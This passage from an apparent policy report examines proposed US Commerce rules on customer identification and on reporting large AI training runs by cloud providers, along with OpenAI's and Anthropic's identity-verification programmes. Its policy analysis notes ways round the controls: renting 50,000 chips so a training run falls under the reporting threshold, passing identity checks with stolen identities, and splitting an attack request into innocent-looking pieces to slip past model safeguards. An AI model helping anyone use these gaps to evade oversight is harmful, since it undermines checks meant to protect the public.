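The annual form did not require providers to send Commerce a list of their foreign customers. *Commerce Department Proposes KYC, AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, described these procedures as "identifying and reporting foreign customers to Commerce", which could suggest otherwise. Providers would keep the names of ordinary verified customers in their own files, and investigators could ask for them. The main exception was a separate duty to identify foreign customers who trained large AI models.

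Commerce could inspect a CIP, point out its shortcomings and set a deadline for fixing them. It could also request an audit. A provider that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

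With penalties this large, a provider would have good reason to keep its paperwork in order. It is less certain that it would look closely at its customers, because Commerce planned to review mostly descriptions of procedures and did not propose to test those procedures by sending in fake customers.

### The exemption for abuse-deterrence programmes

A provider could avoid the identification and certification duties by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program and persuading the Secretary of Commerce that it followed security best practices. Before deciding, the Secretary would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

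Such a programme would look for "red flags", which are signs of possible hacking. They might include suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim. The provider would then respond in proportion. It might watch the account more closely, contact the customer, accept only trusted payment methods, close the account or notify the police. A board of directors or senior manager would have to approve the programme, and the provider would have to train its staff and supervise its resellers.

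A provider could help its application for an exemption by volunteering technical evidence to law enforcement, or by joining a group of cloud companies that shared data about threats while protecting customers' privacy. Providers could also seek an exemption for a particular foreign reseller.

The exemption was probably the most promising part of the rule as a defence against hacking. A hacker with a convincing stolen passport could pass an identity check, but a provider that watched for attacks might still notice the hacking. A company could also use such a programme against American hackers, whom the identity checks were not meant to catch.

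But an applicant would have had little idea how to qualify for an exemption. Commerce had not decided which best practices it would accept, and asked commenters whether suitable ones existed. The rule set no deadline for the Secretary's decision, and the Secretary could revoke an exemption at any time. A small company might have found it safer to verify its customers' identities than to build a security programme without knowing whether five parts of the government would approve it. An exempt company would still have had to report large training runs.

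### What Commerce expected the checks to cost

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies sold IaaS.

Commerce counted 25 main providers for its low estimate and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for its high one, though it thought most of them did not sell cloud services. It assumed each company would open 100 accounts a year subject to the rule in the low case and 1,000 in the high case. Checking each new account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39.

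| Annual cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learning about the rule | $3,000 | $0.4 million |
| Developing a CIP | $25,000 | $2.3 million |
| Checking customers and running the CIP | $78,000 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the CIP | $97,000 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certification | $35,000 | $6.6 million |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,000 | $2.9 million |
| Processing reports about resellers and AI training | $26,000 | $15.2 million |
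| **Total** | **$277,000** | **$171.7 million** |

(The table spreads one-off costs over ten years at a discount rate of 7 percent. Commerce's lowest total, $270,672, uses a rate of 3 percent.)

The low estimate is not believable. Commerce assumed that 20 of the 25 main providers would need to set up a CIP, so the whole industry would check only 2,000 new accounts a year, far too few for the companies that dominate the world market. If American providers opened a million new foreign accounts a year, the checks would cost about $39 million at Commerce's price per check. Large companies could probably reduce this by automating most of the work.

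Commerce also left out some costs. It counted only the time of managers and lawyers, not identity-checking software or the business lost when customers go elsewhere. It included new accounts but omitted the work of verifying existing foreign customers, whom the rule also covered. But its high estimate includes hundreds of companies that would never have had to comply. The real cost could easily have fallen between the two totals, but Commerce's figures give little indication of where.

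In both columns of the table, companies would have spent more on updating their written programs than on using them to check customers. If that forecast was fair, the rule risked producing the kind of routine compliance that Findley and his colleagues found among banks.

Commerce estimated that its own reviews would cost $409,200 a year, assuming 500 notifications, two employees for each, ten hours of work per employee and $102.30 an hour. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000. The amount is small for the government, but the mistake suggests that nobody checked the estimates closely.

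Commerce could not put a value on the rule's benefits because it did not know how many attacks used American cloud services or how many the checks would prevent. It argued that the costs of hacking were "undoubtedly high", which is true but does not show that the rule would reduce them by much.

### The objections

Commerce took comments in 2021 and again in 2024. It answered the 21 comments from the first round in the preamble to the proposed rule. Agencies normally answer comments on a proposal when they issue the final rule, so Commerce has not yet answered the 2024 comments.

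The most basic objection in 2021 was that skilled hackers would know how to get around the checks. Commerce did not really answer this. It let providers adapt their checks to their risks and required them to update their CIPs every year, which might help against new ways of evading them. But a criminal who can buy a stolen identity needs only one provider to accept it. A stronger defence would be that false identities take time and money to obtain, and that the records, like those of banks, may help investigators even when a check fails to stop an attack.

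The technology policy think tank ITIF supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers, but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that several deficiencies would make Commerce's proposed solutions ineffective.

Others were more favourable. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called customer identification "an important step" despite its limitations. They were much more cautious about the rule's AI provisions, and wanted Commerce to wait until allied countries had adopted similar ones.

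Most commenters in 2021 worried about the cost and wanted Commerce to weigh it against the benefit to national security. Commerce accepted that some companies would face new costs, but noted that providers would be free to design their own customer identification programs (CIPs) and that those with good security could be exempted. It refused to exempt small businesses as a group, because hackers could launch an attack through a small provider as easily as through a large one. That argument is sound, since hackers would soon learn which companies did not check. But small companies would also have found the fixed costs hardest to bear, as small banks do.

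Some commenters asked Commerce to limit the rule to the products that hackers use most, which could have reduced the cost considerably. Commerce preferred to cover every kind of IaaS that could be useful in an attack. The law firm Fenwick titled its summary *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer, Other Requirements for IaaS Providers*.

Two days after President Trump signed the order, a law-firm alert, *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), warned that it could expand the government's ability to "monitor and track users" of internet services. Under the rule, a provider would hold a customer's name, home address, payment details and a log of visits to the account. Anyone who rented a server to publish anonymously, such as a foreign dissident, would have to trust the provider to keep this information safe and the American government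 not to misuse it.

Commerce responded by proposing that providers protect the records, for example by encrypting them, and show them only to employees who needed them. Providers could share the records with outsiders only if the law allowed it. These safeguards would help against thieves and curious employees but would not keep the records from the government, since one stated purpose of the rule was to make law enforcement requests easier.

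Several commenters asked whether the checks would be compatible with privacy laws in the European Union and California. Commerce replied that either the law did not protect the information or an exemption would apply, but did not explain which applied to which details. European law generally treats names, home addresses and internet addresses as personal data, so providers would have had to rely heavily on exemptions. Other commenters complained that European privacy law already made it too hard for American police to find out who owned a website.

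Commenters also disagreed about exemptions. Some thought any exemption would defeat the purpose of the order, while others hoped to be fully exempt from the checks if they had good security practices. Commerce proposed the abuse-deterrence programme as a compromise.

### Still a proposal

Commerce had not issued a final rule by late 2026. The order told Commerce to propose regulations within 180 days, which Commerce eventually did, but set no deadline for finishing them.

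The government's regulatory agenda offers little sign of progress on the cloud rule. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) covers the rules the department expected to work on between November 2025 and October 2026. Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for that period does not include the cloud rule among its three priorities for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which are a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, copper tariffs and export controls on drones.

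A short list of priorities could omit a rule that was still active. In 2026 the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg published a much longer summary, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. It includes a long-term plan for a rule on the risks of certain data centre transactions, but does not list the cloud rule (RIN 0694-AJ35) as pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, which may be why it omits the cloud rule. Still, Commerce appears not to have finished or formally withdrawn the rule.

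The Commerce Department could still revive most of the identification requirements. In March 2026 President Trump extended the emergency over foreign hacking for another year. His notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), still lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken under that emergency, but records that he has revoked President Biden's order on AI.

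The central duty to verify foreign customers does not depend on the revoked order. The duties for foreign resellers have a weaker legal basis, because Commerce based them mainly on that order. Commerce might be able to justify them under the 2021 order instead, which requires identity checks on foreign "sub-lessees" of American cloud services and mentions accounts held by resellers. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce has not issued a final rule.

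## The 2024 Commerce rule: reporting large training runs

Section 4.2(c) of President Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models on their chips. Commerce published the proposal one day late, in the same document as the identity checks it had been required to propose since 2021. Those checks would have applied to every foreign customer, but most of the names would have stayed in the providers' files. The reporting duty would have given Commerce the names of the very few customers it covered.

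The order (Federal Register, 2023) required a report to include at least the foreign customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The requirement covered large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", a phrase that Commerce copied into its proposal.

The emphasis on hacking probably comes from the rule's legal basis. Biden relied on the national emergency over foreign hacking that President Trump had used in 2021, and explained the connection in a message to Congress (*House Document 118-75*). That emergency did not concern biological weapons, so a model that could help design a biological virus but not a cyberattack would have been hard to fit under it.

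### The separate duty on developers

Section 4.2(a) of the same order created another reporting duty, which is easy to confuse with this one. Companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models, or showed an intent to, would report on themselves. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law about supplies for national defence, so the duty did not depend on a foreign customer or on hacking.

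Developers had to tell the government much more than a cloud company would: their training plans, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity. Commerce later proposed a permanent version of these requirements in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), with comments due that October.

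The order set temporary thresholds for both duties until Commerce chose its own. A developer had to report a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Computing clusters had a separate threshold. A foreign cloud customer's training run had to be reported only if it exceeded both the 10²⁶ threshold and the cluster threshold, and the lower biological threshold did not apply. A foreign laboratory could therefore have rented American chips to train a biology model using between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations without any report, while an American company would have had to report the same model.

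### What would trigger a report

Section 7.308 of Commerce's proposed rule, which AGORA reproduces in full, would require a provider to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction, by or on behalf of a foreign person, that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so further training of an existing model would count.

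Four examples in the rule show how far this went:

- A foreign company signs a contract to train a large enough model on an American provider's chips. The provider must report it.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will spend the credits on training a covered model, the investor must report it.
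- An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client. Partway through, changes to the training give it reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions after all, and the duty to report begins then.
- An American company trains a covered model for a foreign client on its own equipment in someone else's building. The company must report the run, and the owner of the building need not.

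Commerce took the definition of "knowledge" from export control law. A provider knows something if it is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable, and Commerce could infer this awareness if the provider had ignored facts or deliberately avoided learning them. As written, this standard is less demanding than the one for banks, which must also report what they suspect.

However, read literally, the words "could result" would have required a report on every foreign customer with a big enough cluster. A foreign company that rents 100,000 chips to run a finished chatbot could also use them to train a new model, and its provider knows that. Commerce seems to have meant something narrower, since all four of its examples involve a real plan to train a model. It asked commenters which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training a model, but did not propose any.

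Section 7.308 did not require providers to monitor their customers. But in the annual certification of its customer identification program (CIP), a provider would have had to describe the tools it used to detect large training runs, which would have put some pressure on providers to have such tools.

The biggest gap was the definition of a covered model. The proposal listed abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, spreading disinformation and automating attacks, but nobody can test a model for these before it is trained, so providers would have had to rely on technical conditions that Commerce planned to publish later in "interpretive rules". Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that without narrow conditions the definition could cover any sufficiently large model. Agencies can normally issue interpretive rules without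 asking for comments, so Commerce could have changed these conditions without consulting the companies that had to apply them.

### Deadlines and contents

A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction, counted from when it took place or when the provider learned of it. The provider would have had another 15 days to answer a request from Commerce for more information or to correct a mistake it discovered in its report. Reports could have arrived before training began, because the rule covered deals as well as completed runs and asked for expected start and finish dates. But the customer would not have had to wait for a reply from Commerce before starting.

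Foreign resellers would have had to report to their American provider within 15 days, and the provider would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines could conflict. If a reseller signed a contract on 1 March but learned only on 10 April what the customer was training, it would have had until 25 April to tell the provider, whose deadline would have expired on 31 March. A provider would also have had to suspend a reseller that failed to fix a breach of the reporting rules.

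The report would have included the same identifying details as the CIP, along with the name of the customer's ultimate owner. About the training run itself, Commerce wanted:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the type of chip;
- the customer's policies for protecting the model's weights;
- any security breach in the past four years in which someone had gained unauthorised access to weights or source code.

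The proposed rule did not require reports to say what the model was for, what data the customer was using or whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Commerce could ask about such things afterwards if it had national security concerns.

The provider would have had to certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete", although much of the information would have come from the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average. That might be enough time to copy details from a billing system, but it is hardly enough to ask a foreign company about four years of security breaches and check the answers.

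A bank must keep a suspicious activity report (SAR) secret from the customer. Section 7.308 did not require secrecy, which would have been impractical because the customer had to supply much of the information. The law also protects banks from lawsuits by customers who object to being reported, but Section 7.308 gave providers no such protection.

### How large is 10²⁶ operations?

Under the order's temporary test, a model counted if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and the customer trained it on a qualifying cluster. The cluster's machines had to be in a single data centre, be connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and have a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

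Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models when Biden signed the order, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this. The number of chip-hours needed is then:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million. The cost does not depend on how many chips the customer rents at once, because a smaller cluster simply takes longer. But the number of chips does determine whether the cluster meets the capacity condition:

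| H100 chips | Capacity (operations a second) | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations | Rent | Meets the capacity condition? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 29 | $139 million | Yes |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 58 | $139 million | No |
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 116 | $139 million | No |

If both conditions must hold, a foreign customer could avoid a report by renting 50,000 chips and waiting an extra month. It would get the same model for the same rent. It would not need a false name or a shell company, and its provider would not have broken any rule by not reporting. An American developer using the same 50,000 chips would still have had to report the model, because the 10²⁶ threshold applied on its own for developers.

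A customer in a hurry could instead split the chips between two data centres, but would then have to coordinate the training over a longer distance.

The capacity condition was also ambiguous because the order did not specify the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and 50,000 of them would meet the condition at the 8-bit speed. A provider and its regulator could therefore have disagreed by a factor of two about the capacity of the same cluster.

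Commerce could have avoided these problems by dropping the cluster condition when it set its own conditions. It seems to have considered a simpler test, since the preamble to the proposal mentions the computing power "used to pre-train the model" as one possible condition. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. But that test would have missed later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers have since put much more computing power into these later stages.

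### What a provider can know about the work

*First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that providers themselves would have had to determine whether a customer might be training a covered model. Providers already have some of the evidence in their billing records and measurements of power use and network traffic.

A provider cannot calculate the exact number of operations from this information. Suppose a customer rents H100s for 40 million chip-hours. At their full rated speed, the chips would perform 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the limit of 10²⁶, but at 40 percent of that speed they would perform only about 5.8 × 10²⁵. The customer would pass the limit only if the chips averaged more than 69 percent of their rated speed, which would be unusually efficient. The provider could reasonably decide that it did not "know"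 of a covered run, but it could not easily deny that the rental "could result" in one.

The provider also sees how many chip-hours a customer uses, but not which models they go into. Those 40 million chip-hours might go into one model, or into a dozen smaller ones and some failed experiments. Heim and colleagues' proposal to measure how chips work together would help the provider tell these cases apart, but the method was not ready for routine use when Commerce wrote its rule.

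Allison and Triolo expected that cloud companies would need new procedures to learn how customers trained their models and whether they had suffered breaches, and would probably rely on customers to report these details. They also doubted that the information would be enough for officials to judge how risky a model was.

This reliance on the customer's own answers resembles the weakness in banks' ownership checks, but it probably matters less here. A customer can lie about past breaches, but it cannot hide that it is renting tens of thousands of chips, and in 2024 few foreign companies could afford that many. Commerce would have known whom to ask from a report with only a name, a date and a rough size. The security policies and breach histories that the rule also required made up most of the burden and were the hardest answers for a provider to check.

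### Trade secrets and foreign governments

The information in these reports would have been commercially valuable. A rival that knew when a company's training run would finish and how much computing power it used could make a good guess at when the company would release its next model and how capable it would be. A list of past breaches could embarrass the company or help a thief. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce it had "grave concerns" about the whole rule, including its effect on users who value the privacy and security of sensitive commercial information.

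Foreign governments also had reason to object, because a French company training a model on Amazon's cloud would in effect have been reporting its plans to the US government. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Emmanuel Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plans raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. They suggest that the French start-up Mistral AI's influence with Macron may partly explain the reaction. Even so, a company has a legitimate complaint if its main competitors are American and its supplier has to tell the American government what the company is building.

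Europeans already had grounds for suspicion, including Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 about American surveillance and the CLOUD Act of 2018, which makes it easier for American courts to obtain data from servers abroad. Allison and Triolo feared that the rule would strengthen those in Europe who wanted to restrict American cloud companies. If customers moved to other providers as a result, the United States would not get the information about their training runs that the rule was meant to provide.

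Under one proposal, developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. American cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had reported. This would address much of the allies' objection, and providers would no longer have to vouch for facts they could not check. It would not work for countries outside the agreement, such as China, the country that worried American officials most.

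Defenders of the American rule could reply that it would initially affect only a handful of foreign companies. According to Allison and Triolo, most of the important AI developers in allied democracies had also already agreed to share information about their training voluntarily. That makes the rule less intrusive but also less useful, since the companies most likely to comply were already cooperating.

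### Emergency powers

Congress had not passed a law requiring anyone to report a training run, so Biden's order, like the 2021 one, relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Most American sanctions are also based on that act, which explains why the proposed penalties were severe even though the duty was mostly paperwork.

The link to an emergency was weaker here than for the identity checks. Hackers had rented American servers for years, and the government could point to actual attacks. The order covered a foreign start-up training a large language model because of what somebody might do with the model later. Allison and Triolo noted that legal scholars had already worried that presidents were overusing the act, and that a successful court challenge could damage the sanctions system as well as the rule. Nobody tested the argument on training runs, because Commerce never issued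 a final rule.

The emergency basis also made the duty easy to abolish. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Two months later, the White House confirmed that the emergency over hacking and the 2021 order on identity checks remained in force.

The revocation of the 2023 order did not formally withdraw the proposed rule, but it removed both the instruction behind section 7.308 and the temporary 10²⁶ test. It also ended the 2023 order's separate duty on developers. No cloud company ever had to file a report under section 7.308. The 2021 order is a weak basis for the reporting duty because it deals with customers' identities, records and access to accounts and does not mention AI training. The government would probably need a new executive order or an act of Congress to revive the duty.

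The government has since addressed large foreign users of American chips again, through an export rule of November 2026. That rule also depends on "knowledge", but according to Morrison Foerster, its trigger is the computing capacity a data centre provides to Chinese-owned companies, rather than the size of a training run. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s by Commerce's measure of chip performance, compared with 100,000 in Biden's cluster condition. A provider can count chips far more easily than operations, so this trigger avoids most of the guesswork in section 7.308.

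### Whether 10²⁶ still marks the most capable models

No known model had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training when Biden signed the order, but some had by 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released that year, each took roughly four to five times that many. Developers seldom publish their totals, so any count of such models is an estimate, but as of late 2026 the leading American developers have very probably all passed 10²⁶.

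Section 7.308 would not have required a report on either Grok model. xAI is an American company and trained both in its own data centre, so there was no foreign customer and no cloud provider to report one. The order's duty on developers would have covered both models if it had remained in force.

A fixed number of operations no longer corresponds to a fixed level of ability, although developers who apply the same methods on a larger scale generally still get a better model. DeepSeek, for example, built its reasoning model on a base model far below the 10²⁶ limit. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, though Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less computing power to train. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. Models of this type also improve when they spend longer working on each answer, and measures of training compute don't include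 that computation.

With a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Commerce would therefore have learned who was spending the most on training. That would have been useful to know about a foreign customer in 2025, but a model like DeepSeek's could have been trained without triggering a report.

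## Checks by companies that sell access to AI models

If the Commerce Department had adopted its reporting rule, it would have learned which foreign companies were training large models, but not who used those models afterwards. The proposed identity checks also appear to leave out API access, because API customers do not run software of their own choice. Usually only the model provider can see both a customer's account and their requests, so it is the obvious company to check these customers.

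By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both checking the identities of some, but not all, of their customers. They mostly ask for identification from people who want fewer restrictions on sensitive work, such as looking for security holes, and from people whose accounts have raised suspicion. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives compliance with legal obligations as one reason for the checks but does not name a law. The companies mostly decide for themselves whom to check and what evidence to accept.

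### Who should do the checking

Microsoft made an early proposal in May 2023, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It expanded banking's KYC principle into "KY3C", which stands for knowing your cloud, your customers and your content. The developer of a powerful model would have to run it in a data centre with a government licence. The data centre's operator would find out who was using the model, but only in some cases, such as "sensitive uses". Some AI-generated material, such as video and audio, would be labelled so that the public could recognise it.

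Only the duty to know customers involves checking people, and Microsoft assigned it to the data centre operator rather than the model developer. This made sense for Microsoft, which ran GPT-4 in its own data centres and sold access through an API, but less sense for a cloud company that only rents chips to a start-up, because it never deals with the start-up's users. Microsoft acknowledged that it was still undecided who should collect and keep the customer data.

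A new regulator would have provided the authority for these checks and licensed both the data centres and the most capable models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for a licensing system a week earlier. Microsoft endorsed the idea and suggested using training compute at first to decide which models needed a licence, then moving to a test of what the models could do. Congress did not create the licence. Microsoft later offered to work with its customers on applying KY3C, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft outlines its 'AI Customer Commitments' to keep artificial intelligence in check*.

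OpenAI's best-practice guidance for developers who build products on its models similarly recommends "knowing your customer" and restricting what users can type, as IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) notes. This is only advice, and it concerns the developers' customers rather than OpenAI's own.

Suppose a small company builds a legal chatbot on GPT-4 and buys its access from OpenAI, which runs the model in Microsoft's data centre. Under Microsoft's plan, Microsoft would check who was using the model. OpenAI would carry out the checks that BlueDot Impact lists, although OpenAI's own advice would leave them to the chatbot company. Only the chatbot company deals directly with the person typing the questions, but it is probably also the least able of the three to recognise a dangerous request.

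### Choices in designing the checks

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict what users can do in risky subjects and lift some of the restrictions for people they have verified. Checking every user would also identify criminals who never ask for special access, but the companies would have to collect copies of identity documents from millions of people who want help with homework or emails.

Anthropic's two leading products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit its help with risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Customers have to pass a check to use Mythos, which gives them the same model with fewer refusals.

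This approach depends heavily on the safeguards. If a criminal can get Fable to write an attack, for example by breaking the job into innocent-looking pieces, they don't need to apply for Mythos, so no identity check will stop them. If the safeguards are too strict, many honest people will have to prove who they are to do ordinary work.

The provider also has to choose between checking individuals and checking organisations. An organisation is easier to look up, usually has more to lose and can supervise its staff. But approving a company does not identify which employee is using the model. An analyst named Litan made this point to IT Brew about OpenAI's first checks, which verified organisations but not their individual users. A scheme open only to organisations would also exclude independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, many of whom find and fix security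 holes.

A provider learns little about what an applicant intends to do from a name. It can ask about the applicant's purpose, but the applicant can lie. Professional certificates and published work are harder to invent, though they only show what the applicant has already done.

A check at sign-up cannot detect a customer who later turns dishonest or a thief who later takes over the account. Verified accounts are especially attractive to thieves because they have fewer restrictions. Both companies therefore require extra account security in their cybersecurity programmes and keep automatic safeguards running after approval.

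### OpenAI's verified organisations

OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API in 2025. The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, apply to certain products, features, models and programmes. OpenAI may check the business, a person's identity, or both, depending on what the customer wants. Advertisers need only the business check.

For OpenAI's business check, an organisation gives its legal name, address and contact details, and describes its activities or how it intends to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence that the applicant has authority to apply. It may compare the answers with company registers or tax records. Much of this resembles a bank's customer identification program (CIP), but the listed requirements do not mention beneficial owners. A hostile group that controlled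 a properly registered company might therefore pass, unless OpenAI's additional risk screening caught it.

The identity check requires an original government-issued photo ID and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, residence permits and American work permits, but not scans or digital licences. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This makes it harder to open many accounts with one passport, but it could inconvenience a consultant who works for several small companies.

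OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for identification to confirm that they are eligible for its services. The company says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it cannot make exceptions.

### OpenAI's access for security work

In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who defend computer systems. It began with automated identity checks and later added levels of access for people willing to provide more evidence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Digital Today reported that by May the programme had thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

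The programme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks on a system to test its security. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI reduces refusals for its GPT-6.2 models only under Red, so a researcher normally has to work for an approved organisation to get the fuller access to those models, however good their own record is.

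Individuals who want OpenAI's trusted cyber access must be at least 18 and pass a government ID check and other KYC checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one signing in. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the security requirements. Users who later turn off the required protection can lose access and have to verify their identity again.

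Organisations apply separately, identifying themselves and a contact person, describing their professional work and explaining how they plan to use the programme. Their answers become part of their contract with OpenAI, so a false answer could break the contract as well as the programme's rules. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which has little to do with whether the applicant is dangerous.

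After approval, an administrator must give particular staff or projects access, and the reduced refusals apply only to requests for which the user or the software turns Daybreak on. Customers may not resell the access or build it into products for other people. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval, API requests must also come from internet addresses on an approved list.

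OpenAI has a separate programme for biology, open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the things OpenAI considers. Reviewing these controls serves a different purpose from an identity check, because even a laboratory with honest staff could cause harm if it handled dangerous material carelessly or let someone steal its login details.

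### Anthropic's checks on suspicious accounts

Anthropic began limited identity checks in April 2026. They drew much more attention in June, when the company published a new privacy policy taking effect on 8 July. Under the policy, it may ask for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a facial geometry template (a set of measurements software uses to compare faces). A spokesperson said this applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

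Anthropic's help page lists more reasons for identity checks than the spokesperson gave. Users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The spokesperson may have been describing how Anthropic used the checks in June, but the company can use them more widely under its written terms without changing its rules.

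TechCrunch reported the change in *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) and noted that it came while Anthropic was trying to placate the Trump administration. Ten days earlier, the government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two models. Checking passports would help Anthropic comply with that order, but the order can't explain why the company started the checks in April.

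Anthropic uses a contractor, Persona Identities, to collect the documents and compare the photographs. An individual needs an original government document and a phone with a camera. Anthropic now also verifies organisations, asking for their legal name, address and registration number and the identity of the person applying. Like OpenAI, it does not list beneficial owners among the details it requests.

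The July privacy policy covers only people with Free, Pro or Max accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Business customers and API users have separate terms, but they may still have to verify their identity to use restricted capabilities.

### Applying to use Claude Mythos

Anthropic at first chose the users of its Mythos models itself, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic planned to favour providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of important open-source software and safety testers.

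Security workers can now apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels, all of which include Mythos:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming security holes | Authorised attacks to test security, building attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
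| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

Mythos was previously available to a list of chosen partners. Now a freelance researcher with a paid account can apply and may get an answer in two days. At this level, applicants must accept the terms, and the check consists mostly of a passport and their own description of their security work.

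Anthropic wants much stronger evidence for Red Team Access. An established testing firm can rely on a recognised accreditation, or on recent public credit for finding a security hole. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in attacking systems, and publish information about its services. It must also supply a recent client reference, test report or contract, with confidential details removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

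An impostor would find these requirements harder to meet than a request for a passport. They could buy a stolen identity in an afternoon, but building a testing firm with a year of history and certified staff would take far more effort. A government that wanted access badly enough would still have the resources to do it.

The staff who use the model may get less scrutiny than the person who applies. The organisation itself attests that it has the required security controls, which for the two higher levels include background checks. Approval covers every user on a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access. A bank similarly relies on its customers when it accepts a company's own statement of who owns it.

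Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". It does not say which agency takes part, what information the agency sees, or whether the agency can veto an application. The arrangement gives the government some influence over individual customers, without a public rule on how the government will use that influence.

A separate programme covers researchers in the life sciences. Approval for cybersecurity work does not relax the model's safeguards in biology, so a verified security tester still faces the normal restrictions on questions about biological viruses.

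Approved firms that want to use the model to serve clients need another approval for each service. In one permitted arrangement, the firm's own staff use Claude and give the client a finished report. In another, customers use a defensive product but cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers send their own prompts.

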